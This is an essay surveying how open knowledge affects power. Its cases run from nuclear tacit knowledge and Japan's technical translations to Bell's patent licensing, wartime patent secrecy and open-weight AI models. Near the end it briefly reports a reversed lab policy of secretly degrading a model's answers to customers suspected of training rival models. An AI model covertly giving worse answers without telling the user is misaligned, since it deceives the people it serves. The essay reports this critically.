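### Can people forget how to build a bomb?

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi put far more weight on skill. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they argued that if design work stopped and the last designers trained no successors, the world would in an important sense have uninvented nuclear weapons. The physics textbooks would survive, but a government that wanted the weapons again would have to do something closer to reinventing them than following instructions.

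Some of their evidence comes from interviews with weapons designers at Los Alamos and Livermore, which MacKenzie reports at length in *Knowing Machines*. By the late 1980s the designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they still thought a prediction "pretty good" if the measured force of a test came within 25 percent of it. They relied on judgment to decide which parts of a program to trust. A newcomer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer tried to put what he knew into a classified textbook but gave up. Depending on who was counting, the United States had between fifty and seventy people who could do the work well.

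The history of the bomb also suggests that documents are not enough. In MacKenzie's chronology, countries that came later took longer to build it than the first one did, even though more and more of the physics was in print.

| Country | Programme began | First atomic test | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |
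| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 10 |

The Soviet team took longer to build an atomic bomb than the Americans did, even though it had Fuchs's description of the American design. MacKenzie counts the Soviet effort from the year Stalin made the bomb a priority.

These dates are weaker evidence for the theory than they seem. The United States was at war and spent on a scale that no later country could match, and producing uranium or plutonium took up much of the time in every programme. Britain also took longer than the Soviet Union, which had only papers, even though several British scientists had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos and brought back some of the tacit knowledge. If skill had been the main obstacle, we would expect Britain to have been faster.

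MacKenzie acknowledges other weaknesses in the argument. The overseas programmes' first tests all seem to have worked, which weakens any strong claim that the skill is hard to recreate. The designers he interviewed had a motive to call their judgment irreplaceable, because some of them were fighting a proposed ban on nuclear tests. They were also talking about highly refined weapons, and the physics of a large, crude one allows more error. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly.

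A state that stops practising seems to lose the ability to make its best weapons long before it loses the ability to make bad ones. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats this loss as useful because the erosion of tacit knowledge is one of the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

### Why a fighter jet is harder to copy than a battleship

Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argued that latecomers could once catch up easily in advanced weapons by copying the leader's inventions, but no longer can. Scholars of international relations have often assumed that copying still makes catching up easy. Before the First World War, Imperial Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* and so threatened British control of the seas. A century later, China was struggling to bring its jet fighters up to the American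 standard, even though it had opportunities to examine foreign equipment and steal files over the internet that Germany had lacked.

The Gillis attribute this to complexity. A modern fighter has so many interdependent parts that tiny flaws can ruin the whole aircraft. On the defence website War on the Rocks, they wrote that such a machine needs years of testing and refinement before it works as well as a Swiss watch. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), they pointed out that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter, and named engines and aerospace software as areas where China lagged.

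A machine with more parts is harder to copy. Suppose that a machine works only if all its parts do, and that a copier gets each part right with probability 0.999. The chance that the whole machine works is then 0.999 raised to the power of the number of parts. That is about 90 percent for 100 parts, about 37 percent for 1,000, and less than one in 20,000 for 10,000 parts. Real aircraft have back-up systems, so these figures exaggerate the difficulty, but it still grows with the number of parts. If the copy fails, the copier can't learn from a stolen drawing which of the 10,000 parts is slightly wrong.

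A comparison of one battleship with one generation of jets is a small basis for a general law, and a finding of "not yet" may later stop being true. The comparison also covers only the most demanding machines. A country that cannot match the best fighter may still do a lot of damage with cheaper missiles, much as Orwell's rebels did with rifles. Software is different because a stolen program runs as well for the thief as for the owner, provided the thief has the compute.

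### Japan writes a dictionary

All these cases concern weapons, whose makers had reason to keep the last details secret. Nineteenth-century manufacturing was far more open. By the time Japan began trading with the West in 1858, Britain had long since dropped its ban on exporting machinery, and anyone who read English could learn from a published manual how to lay out and run a cotton mill.

Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, used library catalogues to count the technical books available in 33 languages. They found that in 1870, 84 percent of all technical books were in English, French, German or Italian. Someone who read only Arabic had 71 to choose from, and Japanese readers were not much better off.

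Part of the difficulty was that Japanese had no words for the things the books described. The government set up the Institute of Barbarian Books to compile dictionaries, and its translators built new terms from Chinese characters that educated readers already knew. A telegraph became *denshin*, from the characters for "electric" and "message". A small English–Japanese dictionary appeared in 1862 and a much larger one in 1871. Japanese gained about 100 new words a year before the 1860s and more than 1,000 a year after the larger dictionary came out. Translators put eight Western technical books into Japanese between 1500 and 1860, and the total reached 608 by 1900. About three-quarters of the translators whom Juhász and colleagues could trace were government employees. Private publishers had little reason to pay for translations that a competitor could paraphrase. By 1890 only English and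 French had more technical books than Japanese.

One early case shows how much time the dictionaries saved. A lord named Shimazu Nariakira sent an English book to Nagasaki to be translated into Dutch, which his adviser Ishikawa Masatatsu could read. The translation alone took a year. The book turned out to be about cotton spinning, and it prompted the plan for Japan's first modern cotton mill, which Ishikawa established and which opened in 1867. Later mills ran their own training schools, where the textbooks were mostly translations of catalogues and instructions from Platt Brothers, a British firm that sold textile machinery.

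Japan's exports changed soon after the books arrived. In 1883, four-fifths of them were still raw or barely processed goods. By 1896, the share of manufactures had tripled to around 60 percent. No other country in the study had a comparable shift.

A coincidence of dates could have many causes, so Juhász and colleagues looked for a difference between industries. If the books mattered, industries that could use British inventions should have grown faster than industries that could not. To measure this, they compared the wording of 460 English technical books, sorted by industry, with summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. The method treats each text as a list of word counts, *a* and *b*, and calculates

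$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

The top line multiplies the two counts for each word and adds up the results. The bottom line corrects for the length of the texts. Two texts that use the same words in the same proportions score 1, and two with no words in common score 0. Suppose we count only two words, and the patents mention "spindle" 12 times and "kiln" 5 times. A cotton manual that mentions only spindles scores 12/13, or 0.92, while a charcoal manual that mentions only kilns scores 5/13, or 0.38. In the real data, too, textiles scored high and charcoal low.

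They then compared each industry's score with its export growth between 1880 and 1910. In a Japanese industry that scored one standard deviation higher (a measure of the typical spread around the average), exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster and productivity grew 1.2 points a year faster. If the export figure is even roughly right, the difference is very large, since a gap of that size compounds to more than twentyfold over thirty years.

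Comparisons with other countries and with earlier years in Japan also make it more believable that the books were the cause. On average, other countries outside the industrial core do not show the pattern, and the poorer ones tend to show the opposite. English-, French-, German- and Italian-speaking regions show it, but more weakly. In Japan, the pattern does not appear until about 1890. Railways, banks and free trade do not fit that timing well, because Japan had opened to trade 25 years before its exports changed and had made most of its big reforms by 1875.

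Schooling is harder to rule out. In Japan, 40 percent of eligible boys and 15 percent of girls attended school in 1874, and by 1890 the figures were 91 and 72 percent. The government also hired 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers. One official said Japan should bring home "a live machine", meaning a person who could teach, as well as a dead one. Trained engineers would have helped most in the same mechanised industries that score high on the patent measure, so comparing industries cannot fully separate the effect of books from that of teachers. Juhász and colleagues describe access to technical books as perhaps necessary for industrialisation, but not sufficient.

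It was also expensive. The foreign staff alone accounted for about 2 percent of government spending in 1876. Japan could afford this because a new land tax brought in, by 1884, about eight times as much revenue per head as China collected. The British manuals were available to both governments, but Japan had the money and administration to turn them into something its people could read. It did so, in the words of the emperor's oath of 1868, to "strengthen the foundations of imperial rule". Within fifty years of that oath, Japan, strengthened by open knowledge, had defeated both China and Russia and annexed Korea, leaving Koreans with less power than before.

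### Do equal chances bring equal gains?

In 1970, three researchers at the University of Minnesota, Tichenor, Donohue and Olien, proposed in *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge* that when the media carry more news on a topic, better-educated people learn more from it, so the distance between them and everyone else grows. They called this the knowledge gap. Earlier researchers had noticed that publicity campaigns tended to reach the people who least needed them. Tichenor and colleagues attributed this to the structure of society rather than to bad campaigns.

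They drew on studies of how news spreads, data on trends over time, a field experiment and a newspaper strike. The strike was a useful test because, if newspapers widen the gap, losing them should narrow it. All four kinds of data were consistent with the hypothesis, though that is fairly weak support. They left open whether a gap closes later, and thought this might depend on whether heavy publicity continues.

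Under the hypothesis, which is about awareness, nobody ends up knowing less. But less-educated people can still lose out, for instance if others hear first about a new benefit with limited places.

An AI tutor might escape this pattern because, unlike a newspaper article, it can answer each pupil's own question at that pupil's level. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, Ghahramani (2026) reported the results of a trial that Google ran with support from Sierra Leone's education ministry. The trial included 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools. Researchers randomly assigned half the classes in each school and grade to use Guided Learning, a feature of Google's AI model Gemini that is meant to lead pupils towards an answer instead of giving it to them. For eight weeks, those classes used it for about half their mathematics lessons, with pupils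 sharing a device in pairs. Teachers in the other classes received the same training but taught as usual.

According to Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), classes with the AI tutor scored 0.26 standard deviations higher, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice as large. Google was testing its own product, but an outside firm wrote and scored the tests without knowing which pupils had used it. The trial can't separate the AI's effect from the effects of other changes that came with it, such as working in pairs at a screen and a more structured lesson.

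Pupils who started with stronger mathematical skills gained more, with each extra standard deviation adding about 0.2 to the benefit. If that holds evenly across the range, a pupil one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45, and a pupil one below gained almost nothing, about 0.06. Google acknowledges that new educational tools often widen gaps, and suspects that motivation, reading and experience with computers hold weaker pupils back. Those are mostly forms of absorptive capacity. Because the tutor explained things in writing, a pupil who reads poorly may get stuck before reaching the mathematics.

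At work, by contrast, less skilled people can gain the most. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents. Their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats, and agents could use or ignore the suggestions. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average. The less skilled and less experienced agents gained the most in both speed and quality. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

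Pupils had to understand the tutor and then sit a test without it, whereas new agents could use the assistant to send a good reply without being able to write one themselves. The agents did learn something from the suggestions, but the researchers mainly measured what they could do while using the assistant. If a company switched it off, the agents would lose some of that ability.

The assistant was trained on the company's past chats, including those of its best agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think it worked largely by passing on what those agents did well, so beginners gained some of their tacit knowledge without working beside them. The experts had less to gain because they already did much of what the assistant suggested.

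## Does opening knowledge weaken those who are already ahead?

The support agents who used the AI assistant all worked for the same company, so the experts lost nothing when a beginner improved. But a firm that shares what it knows with rivals may lose customers to them. Voluntary sharing is poor evidence of how much firms lose, because they tend to share what they can without losing much. Natural experiments are better evidence, because a court, a government or an accident changes the situation of some people but not of similar people, and researchers can compare the two groups.

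In the twentieth century, American officials made one company's patents free to use, put patents on library shelves around the country, and ordered thousands of inventions kept secret. Economists have studied how these policies affected invention, usually by counting patents, and sometimes how they affected a firm's position in its market. None of these studies measures political or military power.

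### Bell gives up its patents

In the early 1950s the Bell System, a group of companies under AT&T, controlled 98 percent of American long-distance telephone facilities and 85 percent of local ones. Its local companies bought their equipment from Western Electric, another Bell company, which made more than 90 percent of the country's telecommunications equipment. Bell's research arm, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor, the tiny switch that modern electronics depends on.

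The government sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from the rest of Bell. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied against a break-up, and in January 1956 the government and Bell agreed to a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. In return for staying whole, Bell had to license all 7,820 of its existing patents without royalties and stay out of every business except telecommunications.

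Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, used citations to measure how much other inventors built on these patents. A new patent cites the earlier ones it builds on, even when those are free to use, so citations by other companies give a rough count of follow-on inventions. The researchers matched 4,533 Bell patents from before 1949 with about 70,000 others from the same year and technical field that had the same number of citations up to 1949. The table shows the average number of citations per patent per year from other companies.

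| | 1949–1954 | 1955–1960 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell patents | 0.179 | 0.135 | −0.044 |
| Matched patents | 0.183 | 0.119 | −0.064 |

Patents attract fewer citations as they age, so citations to both Bell's patents and the matched patents declined, but Bell's declined less. If Bell's patents had lost as many citations as the matched ones, they would have received 0.115 a year. They received 0.135, which is 17 percent more.

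The rise in citations began in 1955, when companies could already have known that free licences were coming. General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse had exchanged patent rights with Bell since 1932, so the decree gave them nothing new, and they did not start citing Bell more. Bell's patents had therefore probably not just become more useful to everyone in the mid-1950s.

Most of the gain went to newcomers. Citations rose 32 percent among inventors and companies whose first patent was less than ten years old and who had fewer than ten patents before 1949. Citations rose 6 percent among all others, an increase that could be due to chance. Before the decree, Bell had charged royalties of 1 to 6 percent of a product's price. It charged less to firms that offered their own patents in exchange, but new companies had few to offer.

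The decree also meant that Bell would never compete with newcomers outside telecommunications, and this assurance may have encouraged some of them as much as the free patents did. General Electric had the same assurance and did not respond, but it probably had less to fear from Bell before the decree. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) puts the value of the extra patents at up to $5.8 billion. This is an upper limit because the calculation assumes that nobody would have made these inventions without Bell's patents.

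Bell seems to have lost little by sharing its patents. The attorney general had asked it to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury", and in 1954 Bell proposed compulsory licensing, though with royalties. Around the time of these talks, AT&T's shares rose to about 11 percent above the level predicted from the wider market. Investors apparently thought that sharing patents would avoid a break-up and do the company little harm. Over the next decade, the staff of Bell Labs grew from 10,000 to 15,000.

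### Free designs and no customers

Almost none of the extra invention was in telecommunications, the industry the government had wanted to open. About 42 percent of Bell's patents were mainly useful for telephones and telegraphs, and after 1956 any rival could build on them for free. But Bell's local companies kept buying from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones to their lines. One witness told Congress that permission to manufacture was "rather a useless thing" without a market.

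Telephone engineers were still finding new ideas, since Bell's own patenting in the field showed no sign of slowing, but Bell's rivals lacked customers. The local network was a bottleneck, meaning something that every competitor needs and one firm controls. A newcomer short of money or machines may find another supplier, but only Bell could sell a connection to its subscribers. The supply of AI chips may be a bottleneck of the same kind.

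The government sued again in 1974, and this time it won the break-up of AT&T. The local telephone companies became independent on 1 January 1984. In *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022) compared technologies in which Bell had been active with similar ones in which it had not. Patenting by American inventors rose 19 percent in Bell's technologies relative to the others (95 percent confidence interval, 7 to 31 percent). Bell's successor companies patented about a quarter less than before but produced as many important patents.

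The local companies bought 92 percent of their equipment from Western Electric in 1982 and 58 percent by 1986. The number of firms making telephone equipment grew from 259 to 403 in five years. The patents from the 1956 decree had long expired by then, so the newcomers' gain came from being able to sell. Watzinger and Schnitzer found a similar pattern after the government broke up Standard Oil in 1911. Standard Oil had used its control of oil transport to shut out other refiners, and after the break-up, patenting in oil technology rose about 15 percent relative to comparable fields.

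These results fit Orwell's argument that knowledge is of little use to people who lack the complements needed to apply it. They also show that the leader may own the missing complement, in which case it can publish its designs at little risk. In fields where Bell controlled only the patents, such as measuring instruments and audio equipment, opening them let newcomers in.

### What Bell hoped to learn from its rivals

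Bell had begun to share its most important invention, the transistor, four years before the decree. In 1952, while the first lawsuit was pending, it offered any firm a licence to its transistor patents for an advance payment of $25,000. It also ran a nine-day course for about 40 companies, which covered manufacturing methods and much of the tacit knowledge that the patents left out. One early licensee was Sony, then a young Japanese company struggling to stay in business. By 1957 it had released a pocket radio that sold more than 1.5 million units.

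Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, found that patents building on the transistor increased sharply once licensing began. Companies that took the course increased their patenting most relative to their starting level, but firms that had not attended produced most of the additional patents. Patenting did not jump again when the licences became free in 1956. Offering licences at a standard price that anyone could pay, together with some teaching, seems to have mattered more than making them free.

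Bell's engineers hoped that if engineers around the world improved the transistor, "everyone would profit from the advances, especially the Bell System", according to internal memos written about ten years later. Many people at the time thought that Bell was licensing the transistor to please the government. Bell bought and used electronics on an enormous scale, and it had thousands of scientists who could understand what others published. Few of its licensees were nearly as able to absorb outside research. In 1959 two Bell researchers invented the MOSFET, a type of transistor that manufacturers have since made in greater numbers than any other device.

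The memos show what the engineers hoped for, but it is harder to tell how much Bell learned from its licensees. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, called the 1949 lawsuit one of the most important developments for the commercial semiconductor industry, and credited Bell's liberal licensing with helping to start Silicon Valley. Bell itself did not come to dominate transistor sales, but the 1956 decree had barred it from that business. If Bell had been free to sell chips to everyone, it might have used both its own research and its licensees' improvements to stay ahead of them.

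### Patents on library shelves

Patents are public, but before the internet they could be hard to obtain. Outside the Patent Office's headquarters, only its regional patent libraries held the full range of American patents, and the office opened many more of these libraries after 1975. In *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021) estimated that local patenting rose by 8 to 20 percent after a library opened, relative to similar regions. Those regions had another kind of government library, according to an American Economic Association summary. This comparison helps to rule out that towns with good libraries were simply more inventive.

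The details suggest that people were reading the patents. Inventors near a new library took up more ideas from outside their region. The effect was strongest in chemistry, where inventions are hard to describe vaguely because the patent has to give the formula. Furman and colleagues also reported, in an earlier version of the study, that the effect disappeared once patents were on the internet, because a nearby library was then no longer an advantage.

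Young companies gained more from easier access to patents than experienced firms with many patents of their own did. In a brief for the Cato Institute, the researchers explain that access had previously cost small firms more. A large company could more easily afford to send someone to Washington to read them.

Larger companies also used patent libraries to find businesses to buy. Temple University's *Does Access to Patent Information Help Technological Acquisitions* (2026) summarises research by Connie Mao and her coauthors on publicly traded firms between 1985 and 1999. After a patent library opened nearby, these firms bought more innovative companies, looked further afield for them and completed more of their deals. The same patent documents could therefore help a start-up invent something and help a larger firm find and buy that start-up. The founders may profit from the sale, but the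 larger firm ends up with the invention.

### Eleven thousand secret inventions

During the Second World War, the US Patent Office placed secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, about one in 25 of those filed. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies these orders. Inventors who received one could not tell anyone about their invention without permission, which usually ruled out selling it. They could not appeal, and breaking the order could mean two years in prison. In the peak year, orders covered 71 percent of applications in cryptography and 61 percent in radar. The office cancelled nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945, though most atomic inventions stayed secret.

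Gross compared firms that had received at least one secrecy order by the share of their wartime patent applications that became secret. All else equal, a firm with every application in a field under secrecy was 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in the first five years after the war than a firm with almost none under secrecy. For firms with fewer than 20 patents before the war, the difference was 67 points, and it was still 40 points in the late 1950s. For larger firms, it was about 22 points, which could be due to chance.

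The figure for small firms may be somewhat too high. Those that later received the most orders seem to have already been patenting less in the late 1930s, although the data are too noisy to be sure. They may also have continued inventing but kept the results secret. Gross doubts this, because earlier research suggests that large firms switch from patents to trade secrets more readily than small ones.

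The secrecy orders also kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms from wartime patents. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared there, but in 1944 and 1946 almost none of those from secret patents did. By 1949 the difference had disappeared.

The effect on later inventors was harder to measure because officials chose the most important inventions to hide, and important inventions attract more citations anyway. Gross therefore compared patents that had been delayed for different lengths of time. Nearly all the orders ended on the same day, so an application from 1940 waited about two and a half years longer than usual for its patent, while one from 1945 hardly waited longer at all. Among firms without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were about 13 percentage points more likely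 to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940, after allowing for changes among patents that were never secret. Most of the missing citations would have come from patents filed three or four years afterwards. Secrecy apparently delayed other inventors' work on these ideas by a few years.

Gross found no such loss for firms that held contracts with the government's wartime research office. These firms could ask for permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers, and they had a customer who was allowed to see the inventions. Secrecy mainly hurt firms without these contracts.

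The secrets seem to have been kept fairly well, at least from the public. Gross listed 1,143 word stems that first appeared in patent titles during the war and traced them through Google's collection of scanned books. Until 1945, words from secret patents spread no faster than words from other patents. Then the use of words from secret patents jumped. Other wartime security rules were also in force, so the patent orders may not have been the only reason the secrets were kept. A count of words in books also can't detect spying like that of Klaus Fuchs.

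It is also unclear whether the country as a whole invented less. The fields with the most secrecy orders were growing quickly before and after the war, and nobody can say how fast they would have grown without the orders.

### When a small inventor needs a secret

The small firms in Gross's study had not chosen secrecy and could not profit from it. An inventor who chooses secrecy can still use the invention and sell what it makes, and keeping the secret may be a small firm's best defence against a large one.

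Suppose two chemists in a workshop find a cheaper way to make a dye. If they patent it, a large company's researchers can read the method and look for a variation that the patent does not cover. The company could also copy it and wait for the chemists to sue, knowing that they can't afford a long case. It may own patents that the workshop needs and threaten to sue first. In the 1930s, government investigators found that Bell owned or controlled 9,255 patents and used fewer than half of them. Keeping the method secret costs the chemists very little, and customers can't work it out from the dye. By the time a rival discovers it, the workshop may have grown into a company that can defend itself.

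Secrecy is less useful to inventors who have no workshop, because they have to tell an investor or manufacturer about their idea. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a buyer can't judge what an idea is worth until the seller reveals it, and then the buyer already has it without paying. A patent makes it safer for the inventor to disclose the idea. Secrecy also fails if a competitor can buy the product and take it apart. Large firms can often keep secrets more easily because they can finance and build the product themselves. Gross suggests that established firms may benefit when the state imposes secrecy, since it protects them from competing inventions.

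A newcomer benefits most when the leader has to share and the newcomer does not. The 1956 decree came close to this, because it opened Bell's old patents to everyone and left newcomers free to patent whatever they built on them. If the decree had opened everybody's patents, a start-up that overtook Bell would have had to license its own invention to Bell. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Ufuk Akcigit modelled such a rule and, as Watzinger and colleagues describe, found that firms that are behind catch up sooner and compete harder, but whoever gets ahead has less time to profit from it and so has less reason to try.

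## Do freely downloadable AI models spread power?

Bell opened its patents under a court order, but several AI developers give away expensive trained models voluntarily. In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, then the most capable open-weight model. Anyone who downloads the weights can keep using the model permanently. Whether it helps a user prevail over others or resist them depends mostly on who has a better model and who can afford to run more copies.

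### What comes with a download

A developer can't take back a model that people have downloaded, as with GPT-2. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, lists the practical benefits of such models. Users can run the model without sending data to the developer, adapt it to their own tasks, and count on it staying the same. They pay only for compute.

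Small models can reach people far from any data centre. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis even without a signal, because the model runs on the phone. The farmers gain power-to without anyone else losing anything.

Developers can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, which makes flaws and misuse harder to address. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a fix works only if the people using the model choose to install it. Licences don't give developers much control either. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, mention allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although the licence forbade military use.

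Downloadable models usually come without the information needed to make them. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Özcan and colleagues note that users cannot rebuild a model from scratch without its data and training code. Users can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on their own examples, but they have to wait for somebody else to make the next one. A few developers do share everything, including a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code together.

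Inspecting a model's weights also reveals less than one might expect, because no one can understand a model just by reading them. But researchers can run experiments on the weights that a closed model does not allow, and can check whether the model behaves as its developer claims.

### How far behind is a downloader?

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured the lag of the best open-weight model by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index of AI ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, so Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out.

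Other measures give different answers. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that only one public model scored higher than Kimi on another index from the same testing firm when it launched in October. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's findings, puts the average lag in general ability at four months in early 2026. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October that the best open model for this work, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

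Public tests may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. One possible reason is that a developer who has seen the questions can train a model to answer them. The figures predate the latest models, but the same problem could affect newer scores.

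All these comparisons also leave out models that labs have not released. Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If the published lag is three months and a lab keeps a model private for two months before release, its staff are five months ahead of people who use downloadable models. Outsiders can't measure this extra lead, so the published figures are best read as minimums.

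### Cheaper training helps the richest too

People who are behind can keep improving without catching up. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) explains this with two effects of falling training costs. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford to reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance each year. Big spenders benefit from this too, so they tend to reach new levels of performance first.

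The cost of training AI models has fallen quickly because chips do more computing per dollar and researchers have found training methods that need less computing. Training a program to classify photographs at a set accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price. Both costs fell by a factor of three to four a year. These figures are several years old, and today's rate may differ.

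Suppose costs fall threefold a year, and a leader spends $1 billion on each new model while a follower spends $100 million. The table shows how much training each budget buys, measured at today's prices.

| Years from now | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $100 million |
| 1 | $3 billion | $300 million |
| 2 | $9 billion | $900 million |
| 3 | $27 billion | $2.7 billion |

The follower reaches the leader's present level when costs have fallen tenfold:

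$$3^t = 10, \qquad t = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln 3} \approx 2.1 \text{ years}$$

By the time the follower reaches the leader's old level, the leader's budget also buys ten times as much as it does today, so the follower is still behind by a factor of ten. Leaders have also raised their spending. If this one doubled its budget every year, it would be more than forty times ahead by then.

Pilz and colleagues assume that people can use only the models they train themselves. But a person with no training budget can use an open-weight model from the day of its release, because Moonshot or Amazon has already paid for the training. In this example, open weights would cut the wait from about two years to a few months. They don't slow the leader, who still reaches each new level first.

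How much that matters depends on the job. Computers could read handwritten digits almost perfectly by the early 2000s, so there was little to gain from a better program. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling, and expect leaders to lose their advantage slowly as others reach the ceiling. A shopkeeper who needs invoices translated may not notice a three-month lag. But in a lawsuit or in high-speed trading, people profit by doing better than an opponent, so someone using an excellent free model may still lose to someone with a slightly better one. Hobbes's idea of power as an excess over others applies here.

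### Ten thousand agents or ten

People with equally good models can still have very unequal power, because some can run many more copies. In September 2026, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents, copies of a model that work through tasks on their own, had found it in 88 hours. If the work divides evenly, a group with the same model but only ten agents would need 1,000 times as long, or about ten years.

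Research rarely divides so evenly. Many of the 10,000 agents may have repeated one another's failures, in which case ten agents could finish with less total work. The small group would also benefit from falling prices. If the number of agents it could run for the same money tripled each year, it would finish in about 2.3 years, compared with less than four days for OpenAI.

Just loading the best open model takes expensive equipment. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill 3,000 gigabytes of memory, nearly a hundred times what a 32-gigabyte laptop has. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out that smaller models will run on a personal device, but these are further behind the best models. Epoch AI found in August 2025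 that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched the best models of up to a year earlier.

Even Moonshot has run short of compute. It unveiled an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July 2026 and stopped taking new subscribers three days later because it could not meet demand. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) suggests that this shortage helps explain why a company might give its weights away. Other firms can then run the model on their own machines, so it spreads much further than Moonshot could manage alone.

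Many users will rent a copy of a downloadable model from a hosting company, which can cut them off just as a closed lab can. Unlike a closed lab's customers, they can take the same weights to another host. This gives them some bargaining power, provided that several hosts have spare machines.

Low prices also make compute less of a limit. In AISI's tests, Anthropic's closed model Opus 4.5 and the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved some easier cybersecurity tasks every time. At advertised prices, each of these tasks cost $12.50 with Opus and $0.28 with DeepSeek, so the same money would buy about 45 times as many solutions from the open model. The saving may be worth much less on harder tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Opus 4.5 in a simulated attack on a company network.

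### Learning from a rival's answers

Open models may stay so close partly because their developers learn from closed ones. In a technique called distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer never sees the stronger model's weights. It still needs compute and a fairly good model to start from, but it can skip some of the trial and error that went into building the stronger model.

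When an AI company sells access to its model, it gives away some of its know-how even if it publishes nothing, because rivals can train their own models on the answers. The customer-support assistant learned from the company's best agents in much the same way. The makers of a jet fighter, by contrast, can sell it without teaching the buyer how to build one.

The leading labs' terms of service forbid this kind of copying. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies had begun sharing information to detect it. They do so through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft in 2023. A copier could spread its questions across several companies, so each might see only a small part of the pattern.

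According to Andy Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), Anthropic had a policy under which it could make some answers worse, without telling the customer, when that customer appeared to be training a competing model. Researchers objected to the secrecy, and Anthropic reversed the policy.

The labs reasonably complain that they pay for the research and have less reason to do more of it if rivals can copy the results cheaply. This is the usual argument for patents. Their critics can answer that three of the strongest companies in the field are cooperating to keep weaker ones from catching up. The effect of this effort is hard to predict, because a developer that has copied a rival is unlikely to publish the details. If copying is a large part of why open models lag only briefly, better detection could leave them further behind even without a ban.

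### The case against gatekeepers

Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, thinks Anthropic's policy was bad, but that its deeper mistake was to assume "the decision was theirs to make". He warns of a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can work on the most advanced AI only if a handful of companies let them. He accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons or attack computer systems, but thinks this is a reason for more independent researchers to study it.

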